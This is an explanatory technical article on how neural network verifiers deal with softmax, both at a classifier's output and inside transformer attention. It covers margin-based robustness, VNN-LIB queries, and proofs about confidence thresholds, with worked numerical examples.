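# Softmax in neural network verification: at the output and inside attention

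## What softmax computes and what a verifier has to prove

Softmax is a function that turns a list of real numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Most neural network classifiers end with a softmax, which turns their raw scores into weights that can be read as probabilities. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image models, also use one inside every standard attention layer. Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network has some stated property for every input in a given set. Softmax is hard to handle in verification because the exact methods were developed for networks built from linear pieces, and softmax contains an exponential and a division.

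### From logits to probabilities

A classifier with C classes first computes C raw scores, z_1 to z_C, which go by the name of logits. Softmax then gives class i the share

softmax(z)_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)).

Suppose a classifier of animal pictures produces the logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| Cat | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
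| Horse | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 |

The classifier's confidence in "dog" is 0.665. That number need not match how often the classifier is right when it answers "dog".

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z_i) gives a second form, which Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, prefer for its numerical stability:

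softmax(z)_i = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(z_j − z_i) over all other classes j).

The second form depends only on differences between logits, so adding 10 to each of the logits 2, 1 and 0 leaves the three probabilities unchanged. The output for class i rises with z_i, which shrinks the denominator, and falls with any rival's z_j, which enlarges it. If the cat logit goes from 1 to 2, the dog's share drops from 0.665 to 0.468 and the horse's from 0.090 to 0.063, although neither of their logits has changed. Unlike most activation functions, which act on one number at a time, softmax makes every output depend on every logit. With only two classes it reduces to the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), where t is the difference between the two logits.

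### The verification question

The perturbation box around an input x, such as an image, is the set of all x' with |x'_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i, so each number in x can change by at most ε in either direction. For an image, x' must also stay within the valid range of pixel values. The verification question is whether the network's output satisfies a property for every x' in the box. The usual property is robustness, meaning that the predicted class stays the same. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) also lists fairness, where a loan decision must not change if only the applicant's sensitive features do, and equivalence, where a small network must choose the same class as the larger one it is to replace.

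Testing cannot settle such a question. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers, so its box has 2^3072 corners as well as all the points inside. An attack searches for a bad input, usually by following the network's gradients. Finding one refutes the property, but failing to find one does not prove that the property holds.

Verifiers normally describe what a counterexample would look like and check whether one exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the specifications in the field's yearly competition have this form, so a property holds if no input satisfies the description. For the robustness of a ten-class classifier, the description is an "or" over the nine rival classes.

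*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gave a complete answer for one classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, finding a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and a proof for all the others. The classifier's certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly, was therefore 95.62%.

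### Exact encoding, bounds and splitting

The standard activation function in this literature is the ReLU, max(v, 0), which is flat for negative inputs and has slope one for positive ones. A toy network with two of them is enough to compare the main methods:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The graph of f stays at zero until x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to zero at x = 1. The property to prove is that f never exceeds 0.6, which is true by a margin of 0.1.

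The exact route is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. Take a ReLU with input v and output y, and suppose that v certainly lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng and colleagues add one binary variable a and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ v − l·(1 − a), a = 0 or 1.

When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = v, and when a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The encoding is therefore exact, and the solver can search over both cases. This is called a "big-M" encoding, after the large constants that switch constraints on and off, which here are l and u. If the bounds show that v never changes sign, the neuron is stable and needs no binary variable. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) uses this to count the program's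 free binary variables, which equal the number of unstable neurons in the network.

The solver's speed depends heavily on l and u. MILP solvers begin by letting a take fractional values. At v = 0, where the true output is 0, the bounds −1 and 1 then allow any y up to 0.5, while the bounds −10 and 10 allow y up to 5. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) warns that this relaxation is often poor, which slows the solver. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the neuron bounds for a digit classifier over all possible images instead of over the perturbation box, the mean solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

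A verifier of this kind is complete, meaning that it eventually either proves the property or returns a counterexample, though this may take a very long time. Bollig presents the proof that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which works by building a network that checks the clauses of a logic puzzle. Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. The method is workable in practice because many neurons turn out to be stable. Tjeng and colleagues could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs for that reason and because bounds often rule out most rival classes early.

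Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds layer by layer, and in its crudest form these are plain intervals. In the toy network the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so f is at most 1. That is correct but loose, since it pairs the largest value of the first ReLU with the smallest value of the second, and no single x produces both. Linear bounds do better because they keep track of x. The first ReLU never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and the second never falls below α(x − 0.5), for any slope α from 0 to 1. Together they give

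f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5),

and the best choice, α = 0.25, makes the right-hand side 0.75 for every x. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the general situation: the linear bounds are exact at affine layers (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), sound but inexact at nonlinear ones, and gradient methods can tune slopes such as α. In the toy case no tuning gets below 0.75. The verifier cannot tell whether the property is false or its own bound too loose, and it has to answer "unknown". This is what makes bound propagation incomplete.

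Branch and bound restores completeness by splitting the problem into cases. The toy network can be split at x = 0, where the first ReLU switches. On the left, both ReLUs are off and f is 0. On the right, the first ReLU is x, so the bound becomes x − 2α(x − 0.5), which equals 0.5 everywhere when α = 0.5. Both cases stay below 0.6, so one split proves the property. In a real network, the verifier builds a tree in which each branch fixes one more ReLU as on or off, or cuts the input box, and it recomputes the bounds on each branch. It proves the property when every leaf is safe and refutes it when some leaf contains a counterexample. Fixing a neuron deep inside the network may not tighten the bounds by itself, because plain bound propagation treats each neuron separately. Akinwande and colleagues explain that β-CROWN therefore includes the split in the bounds through extra multipliers, which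 it optimizes along with the slopes.

A ReLU network has finitely many on-off patterns, and each full pattern leaves a linear problem that a solver can settle, so the search must end. It may take a very long time, since each additional split can double the number of cases. Even so, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, took first place in the 2026 competition, and tools based on bound propagation have won every recent edition, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026). Rounding complicates the claim that a verifier is "complete", because a counterexample right at the edge of the property may pass on one machine and fail on another. Ladner and colleagues gave full points to counterexamples whose outputs missed the constraint by at most 0.0001, but did not let them overturn another tool's proof.

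### Why an exponential and a division do not fit

Tjeng and colleagues state that their method requires a network made of piecewise-linear layers. Softmax is not piecewise linear, and no finer encoding can represent it exactly. Linear constraints with binary variables can describe only a finite collection of flat-sided shapes. The graph of the exponential contains no straight segment, so any flat-sided shape that fits inside it is at most a single point, and finitely many points do not make a curve. The division cannot be encoded exactly either, because the graph of 1/q is also curved everywhere. Some solvers accept products of variables and can handle the division, because p = e/q is equivalent to p·q = e for positive q, but the exponential is still an obstacle for them.

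A verifier can enclose the exponential between straight lines. The curve is convex (it bends upward), so a chord between two of its points lies above it and a tangent line lies below. Wei and colleagues review earlier softmax bounds built this way, first for the sum of exponentials and then for its reciprocal. On the interval from 0 to 1, a single chord overshoots the exponential by up to 0.21. Ten shorter chords reduce that to about 0.003, but the verifier then has ten cases to handle instead of one. A property proved with these bounds holds for the actual network, but a counterexample may depend on the gap between the line and the curve, so the verifier has to check it by running it through the network.

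Verifiers can also use branch and bound here. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) reports that verifiers have successfully split general activation functions as well as piecewise-linear ones. Unlike with ReLU, no finite number of splits makes the enclosure exact. Enough splitting still proves a property that holds with some margin, but the search may run forever if the property holds with equality.

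For ReLU networks, an algorithm can decide every specification written in linear arithmetic. For networks that also use the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of the ReLU, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verification is decidable if and only if the arithmetic of the real numbers with an exponential function is. Alfred Tarski asked whether that arithmetic is decidable, and Bollig still gives the answer as unknown. The theorem does not name softmax, though the sigmoid is softmax with two classes. It also concerns exact answers for every specification, so it does not apply to a verifier that allows a small tolerance.

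### The output and the attention layer

Softmax at the output turns the network's logits into probabilities that no later layer uses, whereas softmax inside a transformer's attention layers is followed by much more computation.

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of words or square patches of an image, each one a vector of numbers. An attention layer lets information pass between them. It multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that token. To update token i, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token j and divides by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. These are the attention scores. Softmax turns the row of scores for token i into attention weights, and the layer's output for that token is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. With the queries,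 keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation fits on one line:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where softmax acts on each row separately and the superscript swaps rows and columns. All three matrices depend on the input, so the layer also multiplies uncertain quantities with each other, a difficulty separate from softmax.

Suppose a token has the same scores as in the animal classifier, 2, 1 and 0, against three tokens whose values are the single numbers 10, 0 and −10. The weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the output is about 5.75. If a perturbation raises the second score from 1 to 1.9, the first token still has the largest weight, but the output falls to about 4.24, and this change affects the input to every later layer.

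The same push has different consequences at the classifier's output. The cat's logit rises to 1.9 and the answer is still "dog", so the push does not violate robustness. But the confidence in "dog" drops from 0.665 to 0.490, which violates a guarantee that it stays above one half. Anyone verifying a network with a softmax should therefore first ask whether the softmax is at the output or inside attention, and whether the property depends on the softmax's actual values or only on which of them is largest.

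## Dropping the output softmax when only the predicted class matters

All the probabilities that a softmax computes share one denominator, so it cancels from the ratio of any two of them:

p_i / p_j = exp(z_i) / exp(z_j) = exp(z_i − z_j).

The exponential is strictly increasing and equals one at zero, so the ratio p_i/p_j = exp(z_i − z_j) is above one exactly when z_i > z_j. The most probable class is therefore the one with the largest logit, and two classes tie in probability only if their logits tie. If the property concerns only which class is most probable, the verifier can drop the output softmax without any approximation.

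Robustness for a class t then consists of C − 1 conditions, one for each rival class j:

z_t − z_j > 0 for every x' in the perturbation box.

The left-hand side is the logit margin of t over j, which is linear in the logits. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) states the robustness of image classifiers this way. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) does the same for transformers that classify the sentiment of a text, requiring the smallest margin over all rival classes to stay above zero. The verifier still has to bound the softmaxes inside the attention layers.

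### Cutting the file and writing the query

Most verifiers read networks in the ONNX file format. ONNX comes with a Python function, `extract_model`, that copies the part of a network between named input and output tensors (arrays of numbers). If the user names the tensor that feeds the last softmax as the output, the copy ends in logits. MathWorks similarly advises MATLAB users to remove the softmax layer and verify the final fully connected layer. Users can also remove a final log-softmax, because it subtracts the same number from every logit and so doesn't change the margins.

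The property goes into a second file, written in the field's standard query language, VNN-LIB. As Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, explain, this file contains the allowed inputs and the negation of the property. Take an animal classifier with two inputs and three classes, where dog is class 0, cat is class 1 and horse is class 2. Apart from a line with the version number, the query for "always dog" in the current version of the language is:

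```
(declare-network animals
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Z real [1,3]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.6))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.3))
(assert (or (>= Z[0,1] Z[0,0])
            (>= Z[0,2] Z[0,0])))
```

The last assertion holds if the cat or horse logit is at least as large as the dog logit, so an input that satisfies the whole query is a counterexample.

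### Bounding the margin as one quantity

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) mentions two ways to test a margin. The verifier can check that the lower bound of the true class's logit is above the upper bound of every other class's logit, or it can compute a lower bound on the margin and check that it is above zero. Both tests are sound, but the first can fail on properties that the second proves easily.

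Suppose the animal classifier's last hidden layer has two values, a and b, and the verifier has already shown that each lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The last layer computes

dog = 3a − b, cat = 2a − b, horse = a − b,

which gives the familiar logits 2, 1 and 0 when a = b = 1. Taken separately, the dog logit ranges from 0 to 4, the cat logit from −0.5 to 2.5 and the horse logit from −1 to 1. The intervals overlap, so the first test fails for both rivals. If the verifier subtracts the formulas before it inserts the bounds, b disappears: dog − cat = a, which is at least 0.5, and dog − horse = 2a, which is at least 1.

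| Rival | Highest rival logit | Margin from separate bounds | Margin bounded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.5 | at least −2.5 | at least 0.5 |
| Horse | 1 | at least −1 | at least 1 |

The separate bounds combine the dog logit at a = 0.5, b = 1.5 with the cat logit at a = 1.5, b = 0.5, but no single input produces both values.

In general, if the last layer computes z = Wh + b from hidden values h, the margin is

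z_t − z_j = (W_t − W_j)·h + (b_t − b_j),

where W_t and W_j are the rows of W for the two classes. This is one affine function of h, and the verifier finds its minimum over a box by giving each hidden value its lower bound where the coefficient is positive and its upper bound where it is negative. Gowal and colleagues call the step "elision of the last layer" and prove that its bound is never looser than the one from separate logits. By the time of *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) it was a routine part of the set-up.

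The first test can fail even with the best possible bounds on the individual logits. If a and b can vary freely, the intervals in the example are already the best possible, and they still overlap. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that the second test is exact when the bounds on the margins are the best possible: it succeeds if and only if the class is a robust and unique winner. Verifiers seldom have such bounds. In a real network, a and b depend on the same input and may never reach their extremes together, and plain intervals lose such dependencies at every layer. Merging the margin into the last layer prevents this loss only in that layer. Linear bound propagation can preserve dependencies across more layers by starting from the margin and working back towards the input.

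### Ties

Gowal and colleagues' condition, z_j − z_t ≤ 0, allows a tie between the true class and another class. The exactness result just mentioned requires a strict inequality, which excludes ties. The query above uses `>=`, so a tie counts as a counterexample; with `>` it would not.

The deployed program has its own rule for breaking ties. NumPy's `argmax`, for example, returns the first of the tied classes. A query that matched this rule would use `>=` for rivals listed before the true class and `>` for those listed after it. Matching the rule this exactly would make little difference, because verifiers work with rounded numbers and small tolerances. Ladner and colleagues point out that earlier competitions checked counterexamples with a fixed tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both answers could in principle count as correct.

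It is simpler to require a small positive margin by replacing z_j ≥ z_t in the negated property with z_j + 0.001 ≥ z_t. A proof then holds however ties are broken. The verifier can no longer certify an input whose smallest margin lies between 0 and 0.001, but such an input is a poor candidate for a guarantee.

### Top-k sets, rankings and odds

Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so it can be dropped when verifying any property that depends only on that order. For example, to keep the same set of k most probable classes, in any order, every logit inside the set must exceed every logit outside it. This gives k(C − k) linear conditions on the logits, or 4,975 for the top five of 1,000 classes. Fixing the order within the set as well takes only C − 1 conditions, because each of the top k logits except the last must exceed the next one, and the last must exceed every logit outside the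 set. The other inequalities follow by adding these together.

Afzal and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 7 that a network misclassifies as a 9 after a small perturbation. The two most probable classes are 7 and 9 both before and after the perturbation, so the image passes the top-2 test but fails ordinary robustness. They also encode two variants from earlier work by Leino and Fredrikson. The relaxed variant requires the top-k set to stay the same for at least one k up to some limit. In the affinity variant, that set must also lie within a group of classes the user considers similar, such as the digits 1, 7 and 9.

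These variants are still linear in the logits, but their logical structure is awkward. A counterexample to the relaxed variant must change the top-k set for every k up to the limit, so the negated property is an "and" of several "or"s. VNN-LIB allows this, but most verifiers work best with a plain "and" or a plain "or". Afzal and colleagues therefore append the logic to the network as extra ReLU layers. Several conditions L_1 ≤ 0, …, L_n ≤ 0 all hold exactly when

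ReLU(L_1) + … + ReLU(L_n) ≤ 0,

so one output replaces the whole list. Nested formulas need further layers and a small slack parameter, which Afzal and colleagues set to 0.0001. A proof for the extended network remains valid for the original one. A counterexample could be slightly wrong, though none was in their experiments.

Odds are just as easy. Taking logarithms of the ratio at the start of this section gives

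p_i / p_j ≥ r exactly when z_i − z_j ≥ ln r, for any r > 0.

To prove that "dog" is always at least twice as probable as "cat", the verifier has to show a margin of at least ln 2 = 0.693147…. The query needs a finite decimal, and for a lower bound on the ratio, ln 2 should be rounded up, say to 0.6932, so that a proof implies the intended property. In the example with a and b, the margin over "cat" is only known to be at least 0.5, which guarantees a ratio of exp(0.5), about 1.65, rather than the required two. The ratio of "dog" to "horse" is at least exp(1), about 2.72.

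### Temperature scaling

Many developers adjust a classifier's confidence after training so that it better matches how often the classifier is right. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 the results are:

| Temperature T | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
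| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, which preserves their ranking. A robustness or top-k proof from before scaling therefore remains valid for any T. Guarantees about odds change, because the ratio of two class probabilities becomes exp((z_i − z_j)/T). For class i to be at least r times as probable as class j, the logits must now satisfy z_i − z_j ≥ T ln r. At T = 2, "twice as probable" requires a margin of 1.386 instead of 0.693. Guarantees about confidence also need a new proof.

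Some calibration methods give each class its own scale or offset, which can change the predicted class. These adjustments are affine, so the developer can fold them into the last layer and verify the resulting network as before.

### What can go wrong

The most common mistake is to leave the softmax in, which rules out the exact piecewise-linear methods and makes bound-propagation tools less precise with no benefit. With the separate logit intervals from the example, the lowest possible probability of "dog" is 0.063 and the highest for "cat" is 0.899. A verifier that compares those two numbers must return "unknown", although a one-line calculation with the margins decides the question. Linear bounds on the softmax preserve some of the dependence between the classes, but they add their own approximation error.

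Tools differ in whether they expect the final softmax to be removed before verification. MathWorks' earlier example removes it first. A newer version of MathWorks' *Verify Robustness of Deep Learning Neural Network* passes in networks that still end in a softmax, but defines robustness by the largest output of the fully connected layer. Removing the softmax by hand takes little effort and avoids depending on how the tool handles it.

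Rounding can also erase the order of the logits, which softmax preserves over the real numbers. A typical softmax routine subtracts the largest logit from all of them before exponentiating. In 32-bit arithmetic, a class whose logit is more than about 104 below the largest then gets a probability of exactly zero. Logits of 120, 10 and 0 produce probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, so the order of "cat" and "horse" is lost and a top-2 rule picks between them by position in the list. Rounding can also create a tie for first place. With two classes and logits of 0.00000001 and 0, both computed probabilities are 0.5, and a program that takes the argmax of the probabilities may return the class with the smaller logit. Taking the argmax of the logits avoids this problem. The margin of 0.001 suggested above also prevents a tie for first place, since it is far larger than the rounding error of the softmax.

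Rounding also occurs in the rest of the network, which runs in floating point, but many verifiers treat the network as a function on the real numbers. In VNN-LIB 2.0, users must explicitly permit this by declaring the tensors as `real`, as in the query above (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026). Declaring them as `float32` does not permit it.

A more serious error is to prove robustness of the argmax for a system that does not use the plain argmax. Suppose the animal classifier sends an image to a person whenever its confidence is below 0.5. The earlier change to the cat logit kept "dog" as the top class but with a confidence of 0.490, so the system would no longer answer by itself. A margin proof does not rule that out.

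Checking only the predicted class can make a system look less reliable than it is. Afzal and colleagues show a photograph that a network classifies as a horse with 85.64% confidence and, after a perturbation, as a deer with 24.13% confidence. This violates ordinary robustness, but a system that rejects predictions below 80% confidence would not act on the second one. Verifying such a system requires bounds on the confidence itself, which depends on the differences between the predicted class's logit and all the others. Verifying systems that average the probabilities of several networks, or weight probabilities by the severity of each error, also requires more than the order of one network's logits.

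### Nonlinear properties in VNN-LIB 2.0

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the original VNN-LIB as a subset of linear real arithmetic without quantifiers. That subset can express every logit property in this section. Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 in December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. It has a formal grammar with comparisons, "and", "or", addition, subtraction and multiplication. Any two expressions can be multiplied, including two outputs. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the new version's gains. Roy and colleagues write that the arithmetic operators are unchanged, but version 1.0 had no formal syntax and tools had implemented incompatible variants of it.

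The grammar has no exponential, logarithm or division, so a query can't express the softmax formula, and the softmax has to come from the network file. If it stays there, a query can constrain polynomials in the probabilities. For example, it can require the sum of their squares to exceed 0.5, which rules out outputs spread evenly over many classes. The missing division matters less, because p_i / p_j ≥ r can be written as p_i ≥ r·p_j.

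Two other additions are more useful for properties that do not need the softmax. A query can name a tensor inside the network with `declare-hidden`. For a network whose file still ends in a softmax, the declaration could read

```
(declare-network animals
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-hidden Z real [1,3] "logits")
  (declare-output P real [1,3]))
```

where "logits" is the name of the tensor in the ONNX file. The conditions on Z stay as they were, and the verifier works on the same file that the developer deploys. A query can also contain two copies of one network. That makes it possible to state, for a loan classifier, that raising an applicant's income never lowers the odds of approval. The condition compares the approval margin at two inputs, so it is linear in four logits. Under version 1.0, users had to merge the two copies into one ONNX file first.

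Even if a query is valid, there may be no verifier that can answer it. Roy and colleagues made hidden tensors, multiple networks and nonlinear arithmetic optional, so that developers could adopt the new format without supporting everything in it. Verifiers report which features they support through a standard command, and the *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports so that users can search, for example, for tools that accept polynomial arithmetic. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 specification, and tools fell back on the 1.0 file when the 2.0 file contained a construct they did not support.

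## Proving that a confidence stays above or below a threshold

A system that hands an image to a person whenever its confidence is below 0.5 acts on a probability, and that probability depends on all the logits at once. The softmax formula with logit differences has one term per rival class, and collecting these terms into one gives

p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(LSE_t − z_t)) = sigmoid(z_t − LSE_t),

where LSE_t = ln(the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j other than t).

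LSE_t is the log-sum-exp of the rival logits, and it works like a single combined rival. In the animal classifier, the cat and horse logits 1 and 0 combine to ln(e + 1) = 1.313, and sigmoid(2 − 1.313) is 0.665, the dog's share from before. Since the sigmoid is strictly increasing, a threshold τ on the probability turns into a threshold on the sigmoid's argument:

p_t ≥ τ exactly when z_t − LSE_t ≥ L, with L = ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

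L is 0 for a threshold of 0.5, 2.197 for 0.9 and 4.595 for 0.99. With two classes, LSE_t is the other logit, so the condition is a bound on the difference between the two logits, or equivalently on the odds. With three or more classes, the boundary is a curved surface, so no finite set of linear conditions describes it exactly.

### High confidence is a convex region, low confidence is not

Log-sum-exp is convex, so z_t − LSE_t is concave, and the logit vectors at which it is at least L form a convex set. If two logit vectors both give "dog" a probability of at least 0.9, every weighted average of them does too. The logit vectors that keep a probability below a threshold need not form a convex set. For example, the logits (0, 1, −9) and (0, −9, 1) for dog, cat and horse each give "dog" a probability of 0.27, but their midpoint (0, −4, −4) gives it 0.96.

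Because z_t − LSE_t is concave, it is easier to prove that the confidence stays below τ than that it stays at or above τ. In a ReLU network with a fixed set of active ReLUs, the possible logits form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides. To prove that the confidence stays below τ, the verifier checks whether the polytope contains a point with p_t ≥ τ. The points that satisfy this inequality also form a convex set, so ordinary convex optimization either finds a point in both sets or shows, up to its tolerance, that there is none. To prove that the confidence stays at or above τ, the verifier has to minimize z_t − LSE_t over the polytope. The minimum lies at a corner, but a polytope can have exponentially many corners, and a local search may stop at one that isn't the minimum.

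A cheaper route is to bound the margins and insert them into the softmax formula. If the margin of t over each rival j is at least m_j, then

p_t ≥ 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−m_j) over all rivals j).

In the example with the two hidden values a and b, the margins over "cat" and "horse" were at least 0.5 and 1, so the confidence in "dog" is at least 0.506. This proves that the system never hands over any of these images. Separate bounds on the three logits guaranteed a confidence of only 0.063. The bound from the margins can still be loose when no single input minimizes all of them. Upper bounds on the margins give an upper bound on the confidence in the same way.

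### Two linear tests

Many verifiers accept only linear conditions on the outputs, so the curved surface needs a linear stand-in. A sum of C − 1 positive terms is at least its largest term and at most C − 1 times that term. Taking logarithms gives

max ≤ LSE_t ≤ max + ln(C − 1),

where max is the largest rival logit. Two tests follow from this:

- If p_t ≥ τ, then t leads every rival by at least L. This condition is necessary.
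- If t leads every rival by at least L + ln(C − 1), then p_t ≥ τ. This condition is sufficient.

For ten classes and a threshold of 0.9, the two margins are 2.197 and 4.394. Suppose "dog" leads nine tied rivals by exactly 2.197. Each rival then has a ninth of the dog's probability, and the dog's share is only 0.5, although the logits pass the necessary test. Now suppose that a single rival matters and the other eight have negligible probability. The sufficient test still demands a lead of 4.394, which in this case means a confidence of 0.988. For a threshold of 0.9 and other numbers of classes:

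| Classes | Necessary margin | Sufficient margin | Lowest confidence that passes the necessary test | Confidence that the sufficient test can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.197 | 2.197 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 2.197 | 2.890 | 0.818 | 0.947 |
| 10 | 2.197 | 4.394 | 0.500 | 0.988 |
| 1,000 | 2.197 | 9.104 | 0.009 | 0.9999 |

With 1,000 classes, passing the necessary test says very little about the probability.

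The necessary test is easy to tighten, because any plane that touches the convex region from outside gives another valid condition. With three classes, a confidence of at least 0.9 also implies that z_t exceeds the average of the two rival logits by at least 2.890. Adding this condition raises the lowest confidence that passes from 0.818 to 0.878, and the verifier can include it in the same linear program. With ten classes, the corresponding condition raises the lowest passing confidence only from 0.5 to 0.529, because one very low rival logit is enough to satisfy it. Tightening the sufficient test takes more work, because a better flat-sided approximation from inside the region has more faces, and the verifier must rule out a violation of each face separately.

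### Choosing the test that keeps a proof valid

A proof shows that no counterexample exists, so a linear approximation is safe as long as it removes no counterexamples, even if it adds some.

| Property | What the verifier searches for |
|---|---|
| Confidence in t is always at least τ | An input where t leads some rival by less than L + ln(C − 1) |
| Confidence in t never reaches τ | An input where t leads every rival by at least L |
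| Whenever confidence in t is at least τ, Q holds | An input where t leads every rival by at least L and Q fails |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. When the premise is high confidence, the sufficient test would exclude inputs that the property is supposed to cover, even though it may look like the cautious choice. With ten classes, an input can have a confidence of 0.95 while its top class leads the strongest rival by only 2.94. If the premise demanded a lead of 4.394, the proof would not cover this input.

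If a counterexample does not violate the property under the actual softmax, the question at that threshold is still open.

### Confidence around a single input

Afzal and colleagues automate this choice of test by translating the property to be proved. Their grammar builds properties from linear inequalities on the logits and comparisons of a confidence with a constant, joined by "and" and "or". The translation replaces each lower limit on a confidence with the sufficient test and each upper limit with the negation of the necessary test. Every replacement implies the original comparison, so a proof of the translated property also proves the original. The extra ReLU layers from the previous section then reduce the translated formula to a condition on one output.

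The grammar covers several variants of robustness. Relaxed robustness allows the class to change if the confidence in the new class is below τ. After translation, an input is a counterexample if some wrong class leads every other class by at least L. Strong robustness applies to images that the network classifies with a confidence of at least τ₁, and it requires the class to stay the same and its confidence to stay above a lower threshold τ₂. One photograph of a ship satisfies ordinary robustness but not strong robustness, because a perturbation lowers the confidence from 96.17% to 22.21% without changing the class. Smoothness limits how far the confidence may move in either direction, so it needs both linear tests.

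The approximation is coarse at low thresholds. For τ₂ = 0.3 and ten classes, the sufficient test requires a lead of 1.35 over every rival. If only one rival matters, that lead corresponds to a confidence of 0.79. An apparent drop below 30% may therefore not be real, and confirming it requires computing the softmax.

The experiments comprised 8,870 benchmarks, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. The underlying collection has only 90 problems on handwritten digits, 305 on CIFAR-10, 45 on German traffic signs and 18 on ImageNet photographs, so the total must count many of them repeatedly, under different properties and thresholds. On the digits, α,β-CROWN with the extra layers did better than Marabou, a verifier based on constraint solving. Marabou did better with the extra layers than with the property entered directly. It ran out of memory on many of the larger problems, so the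 comparison does not cover them.

The effect of raising the confidence threshold depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, a higher threshold turned many counterexamples into proofs. On the traffic signs, Afzal and colleagues got 42 counterexamples, three timeouts and no proofs at every threshold up to 98%. One network classified an 80 km/h sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the verifier began with six proofs, one counterexample and eleven timeouts. At a threshold of 90%, a proof replaced the counterexample, but all eleven timeouts remained.

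### Confidence as a premise for all inputs

All these properties concern inputs near one chosen image. No classifier that assigns more than one class within a connected region of inputs can satisfy the obvious global version, that any two nearby inputs get the same class, because inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, avoid this by adding a premise. Their confidence-based global robustness requires, for all inputs x and x' within distance ε of each other, that

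if the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x' get the same class.

A network can satisfy this if its confidence is low near the boundaries. Global fairness has the same form, except that x and x' differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender and nearly agree in everything else. Properties that compare two runs like this are called "2-safety" properties. The method puts two copies of the network side by side and gives the pair to Marabou, a complete verifier for piecewise-linear networks.

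The softmax has to become piecewise linear for this. The method replaces LSE_t with the largest rival logit and the sigmoid with 35 straight segments, which stay within δ = 0.005 of the curve. Marabou has no "if" construct, so nested minima and maxima select the right segment. For n classes, the paper prints the lower bound on the softmax as

sigmoid(z_i − max + ln(n − 1)),

but the logarithm has to be subtracted. With ten equal logits the true probability is 0.1, while the printed formula gives 0.9 and the corrected one gives 0.1. Afzal and colleagues restate the bound with the minus sign, and the error bound in the 2024 paper also agrees with the corrected version:

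(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ.

The first term is the largest possible gap between sigmoid(m) and sigmoid(m − ln(n − 1)), where m is the lead over the strongest rival. It is 0 for two classes, 0.172 for three, 0.333 for five and 0.5 for ten. With ten classes, the gap is largest at a lead of 1.099, where the bounds on the probability are 0.25 and 0.75.

To certify a network for confidences above κ, the method lowers κ by the approximation error before running the verifier. The soundness theorem also requires the approximated confidence to be above one half. With ten classes, subtracting the error would bring even a threshold of 0.99 below one half, which is consistent with the paper's statement that the method can handle only two to five outputs.

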